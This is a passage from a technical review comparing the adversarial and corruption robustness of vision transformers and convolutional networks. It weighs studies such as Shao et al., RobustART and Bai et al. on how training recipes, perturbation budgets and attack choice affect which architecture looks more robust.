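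Shao and colleagues plotted the loss against the number of steps to check that PGD had not stopped too early on the transformers. The loss levelled off at a lower value for ViT-S/16 than for a ResNet18. This is reassuring for ViT-S/16, whose accuracy was only 7 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, but less so for DeiT-B/16, whose accuracy was 26 points lower. DeiT-B/16 and ViT-B/16 had almost the same accuracy under PGD but differed by 19 points under AutoAttack.

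MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches as a ViT does, but mixes them with fully connected layers instead of self-attention. It still beat every CNN in the study, as well as DeiT-B/16, so self-attention isn't necessary for whatever advantage patch-based networks have at this budget.

### Swin, and one architecture trained four ways

Swin fits the claim that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks worst. Under AutoAttack, its four sizes kept between 2.4% and 7.9% accuracy, less than ConvNeXt-S and an ordinary ResNet18, which kept 14.3%. The obvious difference between Swin and ConvNeXt is that Swin uses attention where ConvNeXt uses convolutions, so if attention itself gave protection, Swin should be more robust. Shao and colleagues attribute Swin's weakness to the small windows to which it confines its attention. They may be right, but they can't test this with their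 data because no released network differs from Swin only in its windows.

The best network in the study is a ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change to the weights themselves:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\nu\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \nu)$$

Here ν is the change to the weights and ρ is its largest allowed size. The form resembles adversarial training, but it perturbs the weights, so the network never trains on an adversarial image. This ViT, trained without large-scale pre-training or strong augmentation, kept 59.8% at 0.001.

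The paper's headline comparison, 59.8% for ViTs against at most 16.7% for CNNs, is between this network and VGG16. It leaves out SEResNet50, at 21.6%, presumably because that CNN has attention over its channels. None of the CNNs was trained with SAM, although the method is not specific to transformers.

The B-size networks also make a natural experiment, because DeiT-B/16 has the same architecture as ViT-B/16:

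- DeiT-B/16, with heavy augmentation and no extra data, kept 20.4%.
- ViT-B/16, pre-trained on 14 million images, kept 39.8%.
- A DeiT-B/16 that also learned to imitate a CNN, a technique called distillation, kept 42.7%. It has one additional input token.
- ViT-B/16 with SAM kept 59.8%.

Training differences alone therefore changed this architecture's result by 39 points, while DeiT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-S are less than 5 points apart. This is the most informative comparison in the study, and it counts against attributing the other results to architecture. The version trained with heavy augmentation is the least robust of the four and the SAM version, trained without it, is the most robust, so heavy augmentation is not enough to make a ViT robust at this budget. The comparison does not show whether heavy augmentation reduces robustness, because the optimiser and the data changed too.

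### Hybrid networks

Some released networks put convolution-like layers in front of a transformer. ViT-B/16-Res takes its patches from the feature map of a ResNet50 rather than the raw image. Its clean accuracy was 8 points higher than that of the plain ViT-B/16, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 12 points lower. T2T-ViT repeatedly merges neighbouring patches before the transformer blocks, and its 14-layer version had only 12.9% accuracy under AutoAttack.

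Shao and colleagues concluded that such layers help a network learn fine local detail, which raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness, and they supported this with attacks restricted to certain spatial frequencies. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. They found a gap of 35 points between T2T-ViT-14 and ViT-S/16, but ViT-S/16 has more than twice as many parameters and was trained on 14 million extra images. DeiT-S/16 is a closer match to T2T-ViT-14, with the same 22 million parameters and no extra data, and the gap between those two is 17 points.

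They also noted that T2T-ViT-24, which has ten more transformer blocks, kept 20.8%, and they credited its larger share of transformer blocks, but the model is also nearly three times as large.

### Certified accuracy

An attack gives an upper bound on robustness. Shao and colleagues also computed lower bounds with randomised smoothing, which can prove, with high probability, that no perturbation up to a certain size changes a prediction. The method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, cleans each copy with a denoising network D, classifies the results with the network f, and returns the most frequent class:

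$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big[f(D(x+\delta)) = c\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Moving the image slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. Most of the old cloud and the new one overlap, so only a limited share of the votes can change. If the winning class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the prediction can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

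$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, the value used here, a vote of 90% to 10% gives a radius of about 0.32, and 99% to 1% gives about 0.58. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the system classifies correctly with an R at least that large.

At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 50.4% for the ViT with SAM, 44.8% for DeiT-S/16, 39.7% for ViT-S/16, 34.8% for ConvNeXt-S, 30.4% for T2T-ViT-14 and 26.8% for ResNet50. The pure transformers lead again, but DeiT-S/16 is now ahead of ViT-S/16, which beat it by 18 points under AutoAttack.

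These figures depend on the noise and the denoiser as well as the classifier. Shao and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each network and found it harder to train one for a ResNet. On noisy images with no attack, ViT-S/16 with its denoiser reached 64.8% accuracy and the ResNets 47.8%. This 17-point gap is larger than the 13-point gap in certified accuracy between ViT-S/16 and ResNet50 at radius 0.5. The certified ranking may therefore mostly reflect tolerance of random noise, which is closer to corruption robustness than to adversarial robustness.

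The certificates can be compared with the attack results because changing all 150,528 values of an image by 0.001 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 0.39, so a certificate at radius 0.4 covers every perturbation in the ℓ∞ = 0.001 threat model. At that radius, certified accuracy is 44.2% for the smoothed ViT-S/16 and 39.2% for the smoothed ConvNeXt-S. Without smoothing, their accuracies under AutoAttack were 48.1% and 15.9%. Smoothing reduces the ViT's lead from 32 points to 5, which is hard to reconcile with a large, fixed advantage for the transformer.

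### Other networks and other budgets

Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, attacked a smaller set of released networks with 20-step PGD. The test images came from a 2017 attack competition; an earlier workshop version, by Benz, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, gives their number as 1,000, from 430 ImageNet classes. The published success rates count every wrong answer, including images the network misclassified before the attack, so subtracting them from 100% gives robust accuracy:

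| Network | Clean | ε = 0.1/255 | ε = 0.3/255 | ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, extra data | 90.7% | 77.4% | 36.4% | 2.5% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 85.6% | 70.8% | 31.7% | 3.2% |
| ViT-L/16, extra data | 89.3% | 77.2% | 39.9% | 4.2% |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet only | 79.2% | 55.1% | 23.0% | 2.9% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 86.2% | 70.5% | 36.6% | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.0% | 64.2% | 13.7% | 0.5% |
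| ResNet-50, 940 million extra images | 96.3% | 60.6% | 9.8% | 1.6% |

At 0.3/255 (about 0.0012), the ViTs lead by a wide margin, even without extra data. At 0.1/255, the ImageNet-only ViT-L/16 falls behind ResNet-50. Benz and colleagues note such reversals at very small budgets. This one is due to errors on clean images. The attack lowered the ViT's accuracy by 24 points and the ResNet's by 29, but the ViT had started 14 points lower.

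They also ran the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label and searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters it. It found changes of 3.98 for ViT-B/16 and 1.74 for ResNet-50, while the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W), which uses gradients to find minimal perturbations, found changes of only 0.47 and 0.37. Most of the ViT's apparent advantage under the Boundary Attack reflects a harder search, since the attack ended much further from the best known perturbation on the ViT than on the ResNet.

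Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that ViTs are just as vulnerable as CNNs. They attacked ViTs, ResNets and Big Transfer models (BiT), which are enlarged ResNets pre-trained on large data sets, much like ViTs. They ran six white-box attacks, each on 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly. The budget was 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 on ImageNet (roughly 8/255 and 16/255). Under C&W and APGD, all networks had exactly 0% robust accuracy on both data sets.

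The two studies don't conflict. Shao and colleagues found their large gaps at a budget of 0.001, and their networks had already collapsed at 0.01. Mahmood and colleagues used an ImageNet budget 62 times as large as 0.001. The zeros show that ordinarily trained ViTs are unsafe at such budgets, but they don't show that the two families are equally robust at smaller ones. The models did differ under FGSM, where a CNN did best. The largest BiT kept 60.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 29.8% for the best ViT.

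### Does pre-training explain the lead?

Many released ViTs had trained on far more images than the CNNs they were compared with. Shao and colleagues argued that this did not matter, because two CNNs trained with 100 million and 940 million extra images kept only 6.5% and 8.1% accuracy at 0.001, less than similar CNNs without extra data. But those extra images were web photographs with noisy or missing labels, while the ViTs had trained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled set. ViTs might also respond to extra data differently from CNNs. In the results of Benz and colleagues, ViTs with extra data were more robust at 0.3/255 than those without, by 5 points for the B size and 17 for the L size.

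Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) tested this question with a better design in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. They obtained ViTs and ResNets from the original developers and grouped them by pre-training set: ImageNet alone, ImageNet-21k, or a private Google collection of 300 million images. Within each group, they compared networks of similar size on 1,000 images, limiting perturbations to one grey level. In both families, models pre-trained on more data were more robust. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, the ViTs were more robust than ResNets of similar size, especially to PGD. Among those pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, the ResNets were more robust to FGSM and the ViTs to PGD.

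The ViTs led without extra data, so extra data can't be the whole explanation. The attack was rather weak, though. It took eight steps of one eighth of a grey level, so a pixel could change by the full budget only if every step went in the same direction, and the ranking was not checked with AutoAttack.

### Transfer between families

An attacker without access to a network can build adversarial examples on a different one and hope that they transfer. Mahmood and colleagues measured transfer as the share of images, among those both networks classify correctly, that the second network misclassifies after an attack on the first. They tried three attacks for each pair and kept the highest figure. Some of the ImageNet results:

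| Attack built on | Fools ViT-L/16 | Fools BiT-50x1 | Fools ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.1% | 40.8% | 40.1% |
| BiT-152x4 | 7.6% | 28.0% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.8% | 55.3% | 86.7% |

Attacks transfer well between ViTs and between ResNets, but poorly from CNNs to ViTs. Attacks on the large BiT also barely transfer to ResNet-152, although both are convolutional, so differences in training or normalisation can apparently limit transfer about as much as the difference between attention and convolution.

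Transfer is also asymmetric, with ViT examples fooling CNNs more often than the reverse. Shao and colleagues saw this pattern with FGSM, and Benz and colleagues saw it with a seven-step attack at 16/255. In Benz and colleagues' tests, attacks built on ResNets raised ViT-L/16's error only from 10.7% on clean images to about 14%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that attacks limited to one grey level (1/255) barely transferred, lowering accuracy by at most 2.5 points in either direction.

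Low transfer suggests a defence, which is to keep a ViT and a BiT and pick one at random for each query. On paper it works well. An attack on the ViT alone fools the ViT every time and the BiT 26.3% of the time, for an average of 63%, which would leave 37% robust accuracy. Mahmood and colleagues showed that this sum is misleading, because an attacker who knows both networks can attack both at once. Their method takes repeated steps along the sign of a blended gradient:

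$$G(x) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial x} + \sum_{v} \alpha_v \, \phi_v \odot \frac{\partial L_v}{\partial x}$$

The first sum runs over the CNNs and the second over the transformers. The α terms are weights that the attacker chooses, and φ_v is the attention map of transformer v. This attack succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet.

Against an attacker who could only submit images and read the labels, the pair outperformed a single network by 32 points on ImageNet and 66 on CIFAR-10. Some of that gain may come from the random choice itself, which gives the attacker inconsistent answers.

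### "Each at its best" or one common recipe

The released networks differ in nearly everything that might affect robustness. Shao and colleagues compared models with between 2 million and 304 million parameters. Pre-training data ranged from none to 940 million images. Heavy augmentation is standard for DeiT and Swin but unusual for older ResNets. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) compared released ViTs and BiTs on corruptions and other natural changes. They note that even this fairly close pair differs in optimiser (Adam for ViT, stochastic gradient descent for BiT) and in the use of dropout, which switches off random units during training.

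Released models also differ in clean accuracy, and in the results of Shao and colleagues, the more accurate models tended to be less robust. Of their networks with more than 80% clean accuracy, only the distilled DeiT-B/16 kept more than 30% accuracy under AutoAttack. This trade-off may explain part of the plain ViTs' lead over ConvNeXt and Swin. Clean accuracy can differ even between models with the same name. ViT-B/16 has a clean accuracy of 75.7% in one study, 80.3% in another and 81.4% in a third. Benz and colleagues acknowledge that with public models it is "nearly impossible to rule out all other factors".

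Bai and colleagues trained both architectures with the same recipe. Shao and colleagues preferred to compare networks that their designers had tuned separately, and cited Paul and Chen as a precedent. A recipe developed for either ResNets or ViTs may indeed train the other badly.

Testing each network at its best would be fair if researchers had searched equally hard for the most robust training recipe for each family. Downloaded checkpoints don't meet that condition, because their designers tuned them for clean accuracy and not for resistance to attacks. The DeiT version of ViT-B/16 keeps 20.4% under attack, while the SAM version keeps 59.8% but has 5 points lower clean accuracy. If clean accuracy decides which version to test, the transformer's advantage over ConvNeXt-S nearly disappears. Choosing the SAM version for its robustness is fair only if the CNNs are trained with SAM as well.

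Attacks on released models can still refute general claims. For example, Swin does worse than a comparable CNN, so self-attention doesn't always protect against attacks. These attacks also show that plain ViTs are generally harder to fool with PGD than ordinary ResNets when the perturbations are very small. Two groups found this with perturbations well below one grey level, and a third found it at exactly one. However, attacks on released models can't establish whether the architecture causes this difference.

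### How recent papers use these results

Some recent work cites the 2021 findings without stating the perturbation budget. In the doctoral thesis *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, Luo (2025) scores networks by how much they rely on low spatial frequencies, finds that ViT-B/16, Swin-B and a third transformer are more robust as a group than CNNs, and cites Shao and colleagues as agreeing. In Shao and colleagues' AutoAttack test, however, Swin-B kept 2.4% accuracy, the lowest figure of any network they report.

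Other papers cite work that disputes the claim that transformers are more robust. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* follows Bai and colleagues in stating that transformers are not inherently more robust than convolutional networks when both are trained in the same way. Mondal and Jagtap say the early claims of transformer robustness rest on unfair comparisons. They also cite the zero accuracies under attack reported by Mahmood and colleagues, although those results come from far larger perturbation budgets.

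New experiments don't reliably reproduce the old ranking either. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical images, white-box attacks fooled ViTs at least 99.5% of the time on every data set, and CNNs 79.6% to 99.5% of the time. Attacks transferred from other networks also succeeded more often against the ViTs.

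## Networks trained on one shared recipe, without adversarial training

Training all the networks in the same way before attacking them gives a cleaner comparison than attacking released models. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) did this in *RobustART* for 49 architectures on ImageNet: 37 CNNs, ten transformers and two MLP-Mixers. They then retrained some of the networks with a single training technique, such as Mixup or AugMix, switched on or off. The whole benchmark took about 20 years of GPU time.

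### The recipe and its one exception

Every network trained for 100 epochs in batches of 512 images, with only basic augmentation (random crops, flips and colour jitter). All the networks used label smoothing, which takes a tenth of the label's weight from the correct class and spreads it over all the classes.

The optimiser was the exception to the shared recipe. CNNs used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while transformers and MLP-Mixers used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, with a much smaller learning rate. Tang and colleagues' claim that transformers fail to train with SGD seems too strong. In *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021) trained a ViT-B/16 with SGD for 300 epochs and reached 71.5% clean accuracy, against 74.6% with Adam.

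The difference in optimiser probably did not cause the results below. When Tang and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 and RegNetX (another CNN) with AdamW, both became less robust in most tests. Training every network with AdamW would therefore more likely have lowered the large CNNs' robustness than raised it.

### What the worst-case score counts

Tang and colleagues used nine attacks, including FGSM, PGD in three norms, AutoAttack, C&W and an attack transferred from other networks, each with a small, medium and large budget. The budgets were 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, and 0.5, 2 and 8 for ℓ2. For ℓ1, the main text repeats the ℓ2 budgets, but the supplement gives 100, 400 and 1,600. The supplement's figures are more plausible, because an ℓ1 budget of 0.5 would let an attacker change a single pixel value by only half its range.

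Their main measure, worst-case attack robustness, combines all the attacks A at one budget level:

$$\mathrm{WCAR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]\,\prod_{a \in A}\mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i))=y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]}$$

Here f(x_i) is the network's answer for image i, y_i is the correct label, a(x_i) is the image after attack a, and **1** equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An image counts as a success only if the network classifies it correctly before the attacks and after each one. The denominator includes only the images that the network classified correctly before the attacks.

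The score is therefore the share of correctly classified images that remain correct under attack, whereas robust accuracy divides by all test images. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives robust accuracy. When clean accuracy rises, the score can fall even if robust accuracy stays the same. Suppose a network classifies 60 of 100 images correctly and 15 of them remain correct under attack, so its score is 25%. Better training then raises the number classified correctly to 70, but attacks succeed on all ten additional images. Robust accuracy is still 15%, but the score drops to 21.4%.

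### Transformers lead under attack, CNNs on corruptions

| Rank | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Worst-case score | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNeXt-101 | ViTAE-S | ViT-B/32 | ResNeXt-101 |
| 2 | WideResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | ViTAE-S | WideResNet-101 |
| 3 | RegNetX-6400M | DeiT-B | DeiT-B | ResNet-152 |
| 4 | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-101 |
| 5 | Swin-B | ViTAE-T | MLP-Mixer-L/16 | RepVGG-B3 |

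No CNN is among the five networks that best resisted attack, and no transformer is among the five best on corrupted images. ViTAE is a transformer with some convolution built in. DeiT-B and ViT-B/16 have the same architecture, so training both with a shared recipe is nearly the same as running one experiment twice. It is reassuring that they rank next to each other.

The ranking uses a score that favours networks with low clean accuracy. At the small budgets, ViT-B/16 scored 22.3% with a clean accuracy of 66.7%, which makes its robust accuracy 14.8%. WideResNet-101, the second most accurate network on clean images, scored 9.6%, and its robust accuracy can't be higher than that, so the ViT leads on robust accuracy too. But a CNN with 76% clean accuracy would need a score of only about 19.5% to match the ViT on that measure, so close placings in the worst-case ranking could change if networks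 were ranked by robust accuracy instead.

MLP-Mixer-B/16, which has no self-attention, scored 19.9%, or 12.4% robust accuracy. As in Shao and colleagues' tests, most of ViT-B/16's advantage over the CNNs seems to be achievable without attention. RobustART can't narrow down the cause much further, because it predates ConvNeXt and so includes no CNN that shares most of a transformer's parts other than attention.

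CNNs also differ widely. RepVGG-B3 has almost the same size and clean accuracy as WideResNet-101 but scored 4.1%, less than half of WideResNet-101's score. Under PGD alone at 0.5/255, RepVGG-B3 scored 23.7% and WideResNet-101 scored 36.6%. The result of comparing a CNN with a transformer thus depends heavily on which CNN is used.

Swin is again an exception to the claim about transformers. Under the shared recipe, it was less robust to attacks than the ViTs but more robust to natural changes, much like a CNN. Shao and colleagues had found released Swin networks weak under AutoAttack, and RobustART makes it less likely that Swin's usual training caused that weakness. Tang and colleagues suggest that Swin behaves like a CNN because of its local attention windows and hierarchical layout. Any simple version of this explanation has trouble accounting for ViTAE, which also borrows from CNNs but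 came first under AutoAttack.

### Rankings that reverse

Which family is more robust depends on the attack. ViTs were more robust than ResNets under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM. Bhojanapalli and colleagues saw a similar reversal between PGD and FGSM in networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. They suggested that this happens because a ViT's first layer covers a whole patch at once, so a single gradient gives a pattern coordinated over a large area. This makes FGSM's one step unusually effective against ViTs, a disadvantage that disappears when an attack takes repeated steps.

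The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. Under PGD, DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt at 0.5/255 and less robust at 2/255. The result at 0.5/255 deserves more weight, because hardly any ordinarily trained network withstands attacks at 2/255. ViT-B/16's worst-case score was 0.06% at the middle budgets and zero at the large ones. PGD can also overstate robustness at 2/255. Label smoothing raised MLP-Mixer-B/16 from 0.2% to 8.3% under PGD at that budget, but a Mixer trained on the shared recipe, which includes label smoothing, scored only 0.1% against the full set of attacks at the middle budgets. Some other attack, perhaps in another norm, succeeded on nearly all the images that PGD had missed.

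The effect of network size can reverse depending on the attack's norm. Larger EfficientNets (a family of CNNs) were more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than smaller ones, but less robust to ℓ∞ attacks. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because larger EfficientNets take larger input images. That explanation fits Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about weighted sums, since an ℓ∞ budget allows a larger total change in a larger image and an ℓ2 budget does not.

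Another experiment supports the suspicion. Tang and colleagues trained three large CNNs from which smaller working networks could be cut, and sampled 1,200 of the smaller networks. Networks cut from the same parent share their training, so the recipe can't explain why some are more robust than others. In all three parents, a larger input lowered robustness to attack, while larger filters and a deeper last stage raised it.

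### Mixup and AugMix on both families

Qin and colleagues trained transformers with mixing augmentation but did not test them against adversarial attacks. RobustART did so for two methods, Mixup and AugMix. Tang and colleagues trained six networks with and without each method, holding everything else fixed: ResNet-50, RegNetX-3200M, two lightweight CNNs, ViT-B/16 and MLP-Mixer-B/16. They set Mixup's α to a mild 0.2 and used AugMix's default settings.

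Augmentation lowered the worst-case score in most cases. This contradicts Yun and colleagues, who reported that Mixup and CutMix made ResNet-50 more robust to FGSM. The RobustART result is more trustworthy because its attacks are much stronger. Tang and colleagues give the direction of the change but not its size for each network, so their result doesn't show whether Mixup affects a ViT more than a ResNet. Part of the drop could also come from how the score is calculated, since it can fall when augmentation raises clean accuracy, even if robust accuracy does not fall.

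Another of their comparisons shows how large that effect can be. They trained ViT-B/16 a second time with the heavy recipe designed for DeiT, which includes Mixup and other strong augmentation:

| ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy | Worst-case score, small budgets | Robust accuracy (score × clean) | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared recipe | 66.7% | 22.3% | 14.8% | 30.0 |
| Heavy recipe | 75.1% | 18.7% | 14.0% | 41.5 |

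The score fell by 3.6 points, but robust accuracy fell by only 0.8, a small difference given that each network was trained only once. Heavy training made this ViT much more accurate and left it about as easy to attack. At 75.1% clean accuracy, the ViT still had 14.0% robust accuracy, above the highest value possible for WideResNet-101. Its higher rank therefore can't be explained only by poor training, which might make a network harder to attack because more accurate networks are often less robust.

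Augmentation usually improved performance on corrupted images, and it helped transformers and MLP-Mixers more than CNNs. AugMix raised ResNet-50's ImageNet-C score from 41.4 to 44.3 and MLP-Mixer-B/16's from 26.6 to 40.3. These scores look more like ordinary accuracy on corrupted images than 100 minus the mean corruption error, which is how Tang and colleagues define them. Under that definition, a plain ResNet-50 would have an error of 58.6, lower than the 60.4 that *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports with DeepAugment. The discrepancy would not affect comparisons within the benchmark.

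The Mixer's larger gain does not necessarily mean that AugMix suits its architecture. Under the shared recipe, networks with few built-in assumptions about images seem to have lacked data or regularisation, and anything that supplied either helped them greatly. Dropout, which does not alter the images, raised ViT-B/16 from 29.9 to 40.5 on the same test. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k raised the ViT to 50.2, but raised ResNet-50 only from 41.4 to 42.7.

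### An identical recipe is not an equally good one

Under the shared recipe, ResNet-50 reached 76.3% clean accuracy and ViT-B/16 only 66.7%, although the ViT is more than three times as large. DeiT had reached 81.8% with the same architecture. Tang and colleagues removed a source of unfairness by withholding heavy augmentation from all the networks, but this left the transformers far below their usual accuracy while the convolutional networks stayed close to theirs.

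The absence of mixing alone accounts for a good part of the accuracy that transformers lose. In *MergeMix* (2025), a DeiT-S trained for 300 epochs reached 75.5% without mixing, 78.7% with Mixup and 80.2% with CutMix. By contrast, in Yun and colleagues' tests, the clean accuracy of ResNet-50s trained with different augmentations varied by at most 2.3 points.

The short schedule also matters. Chen and colleagues used only basic augmentation too, but they trained for longer and searched for a good learning rate, weight decay and dropout rate, and their ViT-B/16 reached 74.6%. When they replaced the ordinary optimiser with SAM, the sharpness-aware method used to train the most robust ViT in Shao and colleagues' study, and changed nothing else, it reached 79.9%. ResNet-152 gained only 0.8 points from SAM. SAM also moved the ViT ahead of the ResNet on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, where ViT-B/16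 rose from 46.6% to 56.5% and ResNet-152 from 50.0% to 52.2%.

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, gave the neatest demonstration that a shared recipe can decide the winner. They put considerable effort into finding the best 300-epoch recipe for ResNet-50, did the same for DeiT-S with the same batch size, and then trained each network on both recipes:

| Clean accuracy on ImageNet | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
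|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each network scores higher under the recipe tuned for it, so a controlled experiment that used only one of the recipes would favor the network that recipe was tuned for. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with 100 different random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The DeiT-S lead of 1.2 points is therefore far larger than chance would explain, while the ResNet-50 lead of 0.3 is small enough to leave some doubt. On a second test set, ImageNet-V2, DeiT-S scored higher under both recipes, though by only 0.2 points under the one tuned for ResNet-50.

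They measured only clean accuracy, so their table doesn't show how the four networks would rank under attack, but there is no reason to expect robustness to be less sensitive to the recipe than accuracy is. In RobustART, training with AdamW raised one lightweight CNN's score under PGD from 11.4% to 21.6% but lowered the scores of larger CNNs.

The handicap casts much more doubt on RobustART's finding that CNNs lead on corruptions than on its finding that ViTs lead under attack at tiny budgets. On corruptions, ViT-B/16 scored 30.0 with the shared recipe, against 41.4 for ResNet-50, but drew level at 41.5 with its own recipe. Three of the five most accurate networks on clean images are also among the five best on ImageNet-C, so the corruption ranking may largely repeat the clean one. Bai and colleagues compared a transformer and a CNN with nearly equal clean accuracy and found the transformer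 better on shifted and corrupted images. The ViTs' lead under attack appeared despite the handicap, and it survived the change of recipe in the one case where Tang and colleagues tested it.

### Letting each family keep its own recipe

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, rejected shared recipes altogether. They criticised Bai and colleagues for cutting DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and removing some of its augmentation and regularisation to match a ResNet-50. They argued that this damaged the transformer and that the result is of limited use to anyone choosing the most robust network available. The same criticism applies to RobustART.

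They instead compared released networks, the transformers ViT and Swin against the convolutional networks ConvNeXt and BiT, nearly all pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. They tested the networks on changed image styles and unfamiliar objects, and checked whether each network's confidence matched its accuracy. They ran no adversarial attacks.

Pinto and colleagues tested whether networks take shortcuts. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that either half was enough to give the label, and fine-tuned each network on the pairs. They then randomized one half at a time. Accuracy stayed between 95.7% and 100% with random photographs but fell to between 48% and 53%, about chance level, with random digits. Both transformers and CNNs had learned the digit, which was easier, and ignored the photograph. This counts against the idea that attention leads a network to use richer features.

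On the remaining tests, no family consistently scored highest. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of the ImageNet classes, ConvNeXt-B reached 62.5%, Swin-B 59.6% and ViT-B/16 43.2%. The next size up of each scored 64.6%, 64.2% and 61.5%, respectively. Pinto and colleagues suggest that components such as GELU and LayerNorm, which ConvNeXt adopted from transformers, may explain why the gap between the families has closed. They call this speculation, which is fair because released networks differ in too many ways to test it.

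Their appendix contains an even simpler example of how using the same setting for every network can make a comparison unfair, in this case to a CNN. They had resized and cropped the test images identically for every network. When they switched to the resizing and cropping recommended for each one, the accuracy of the largest BiT, a CNN, rose from 78.2% to 84.5% on clean images and from 30.8% to 58.5% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong. The accuracy of ViT and Swin hardly changed.

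Pinto and colleagues are right that an identical recipe is not neutral, but comparing released networks again mixes the effects of architecture and training recipe. To separate them, researchers would need to train every network with every recipe, in a grid like the one Wightman and colleagues built, and then attack each trained network.

### What later studies add

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) comes close to a full grid of architectures and training methods for networks that learn from images without labels. When trained with DINO, a ViT-B lost an average of 42% of its clean accuracy under attack, and a ResNet lost 55%. When trained with MoCo v3, the ViT-B lost 51% and did worse than its ResNet counterpart. The gap was widest for universal perturbations, which are single patterns meant to fool a network on any image. These reduced the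 MoCo v3 ViT's accuracy by 64% and the ResNet's by 36%. The training method changed which architecture was more robust, so architecture alone cannot explain either result.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied both architecture and the use of AugMix, DeepAugment or Puzzle Mix under ordinary training, then attacked the resulting networks. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) varies augmentation, including AugMix, on a ResNet-50, but it trains its ViT on the DeiT recipe and studies corruption rather than attacks. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) covers networks trained with AugMix, DeepAugment and many other methods, but tests how well they detect unfamiliar images. *MergeMix* tests its DeiT-S networks by hiding parts of each image. With half the image hidden, accuracy was 72.9% for the network trained with CutMix and 67.9% for the one trained without mixing. RobustART's six networks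 from 2021 are still the closest to a direct test. They cover Mixup and AugMix but not CutMix, which most transformer recipes also use.

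## ResNet-50 and DeiT-S matched: adversarial training and patch attacks

RobustART did not test CutMix on the networks it retrained. Bai and colleagues did, but on only two networks, ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters) and DeiT-S (about 22 million), both trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs. Their clean accuracies were almost equal, at 76.9% and 76.8%, so neither size nor accuracy can explain a difference in robustness.

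The training recipes still differed. Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with SGD, a learning rate that dropped tenfold at three fixed epochs, and no regularisation except weight decay. For DeiT-S they used AdamW, a smoothly falling learning rate, and RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix, but removed Random Erasing and two other parts of the original DeiT recipe to avoid over-regularising such a short run. Without a further experiment to separate them, the architecture, the optimiser or the augmentation could explain any gap between the two networks.

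After ordinary training, Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 had 17.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, and their DeiT-S had 22.1%. The test used all 50,000 validation images, so sampling error is only about 0.2 points and the 4.3-point lead is real for these two networks. At ε = 4/255, both networks fell to zero. The lead is small compared with the difference training can make within one architecture. Shao and colleagues measured 30.2% at ε = 0.001 for the released DeiT-S, which had trained three times as long on the full recipe. Bai and colleagues did not run the ε = 0.001 test on a ResNet-50 trained with heavy augmentation, so it remains unknown whether augmentation accounts for the 4.3 points.

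### Adversarial training with each other's recipes

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks on adversarial examples made with a single PGD step and a budget of 4/255. With each network's usual training recipe, ResNet-50 trained normally, but DeiT-S collapsed and ended with about 4% robust accuracy under PGD-5. They attributed the collapse to augmentation, arguing that images already distorted by RandAugment and blended with others by Mixup or CutMix become too hard to learn from when an attack is added.

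To remedy this, they gradually increased the augmentation strength over the first ten epochs, for instance by raising RandAugment's distortion setting from 1 to 9, and then left it at full strength. With this change, DeiT-S reached about 44% accuracy under PGD-5.

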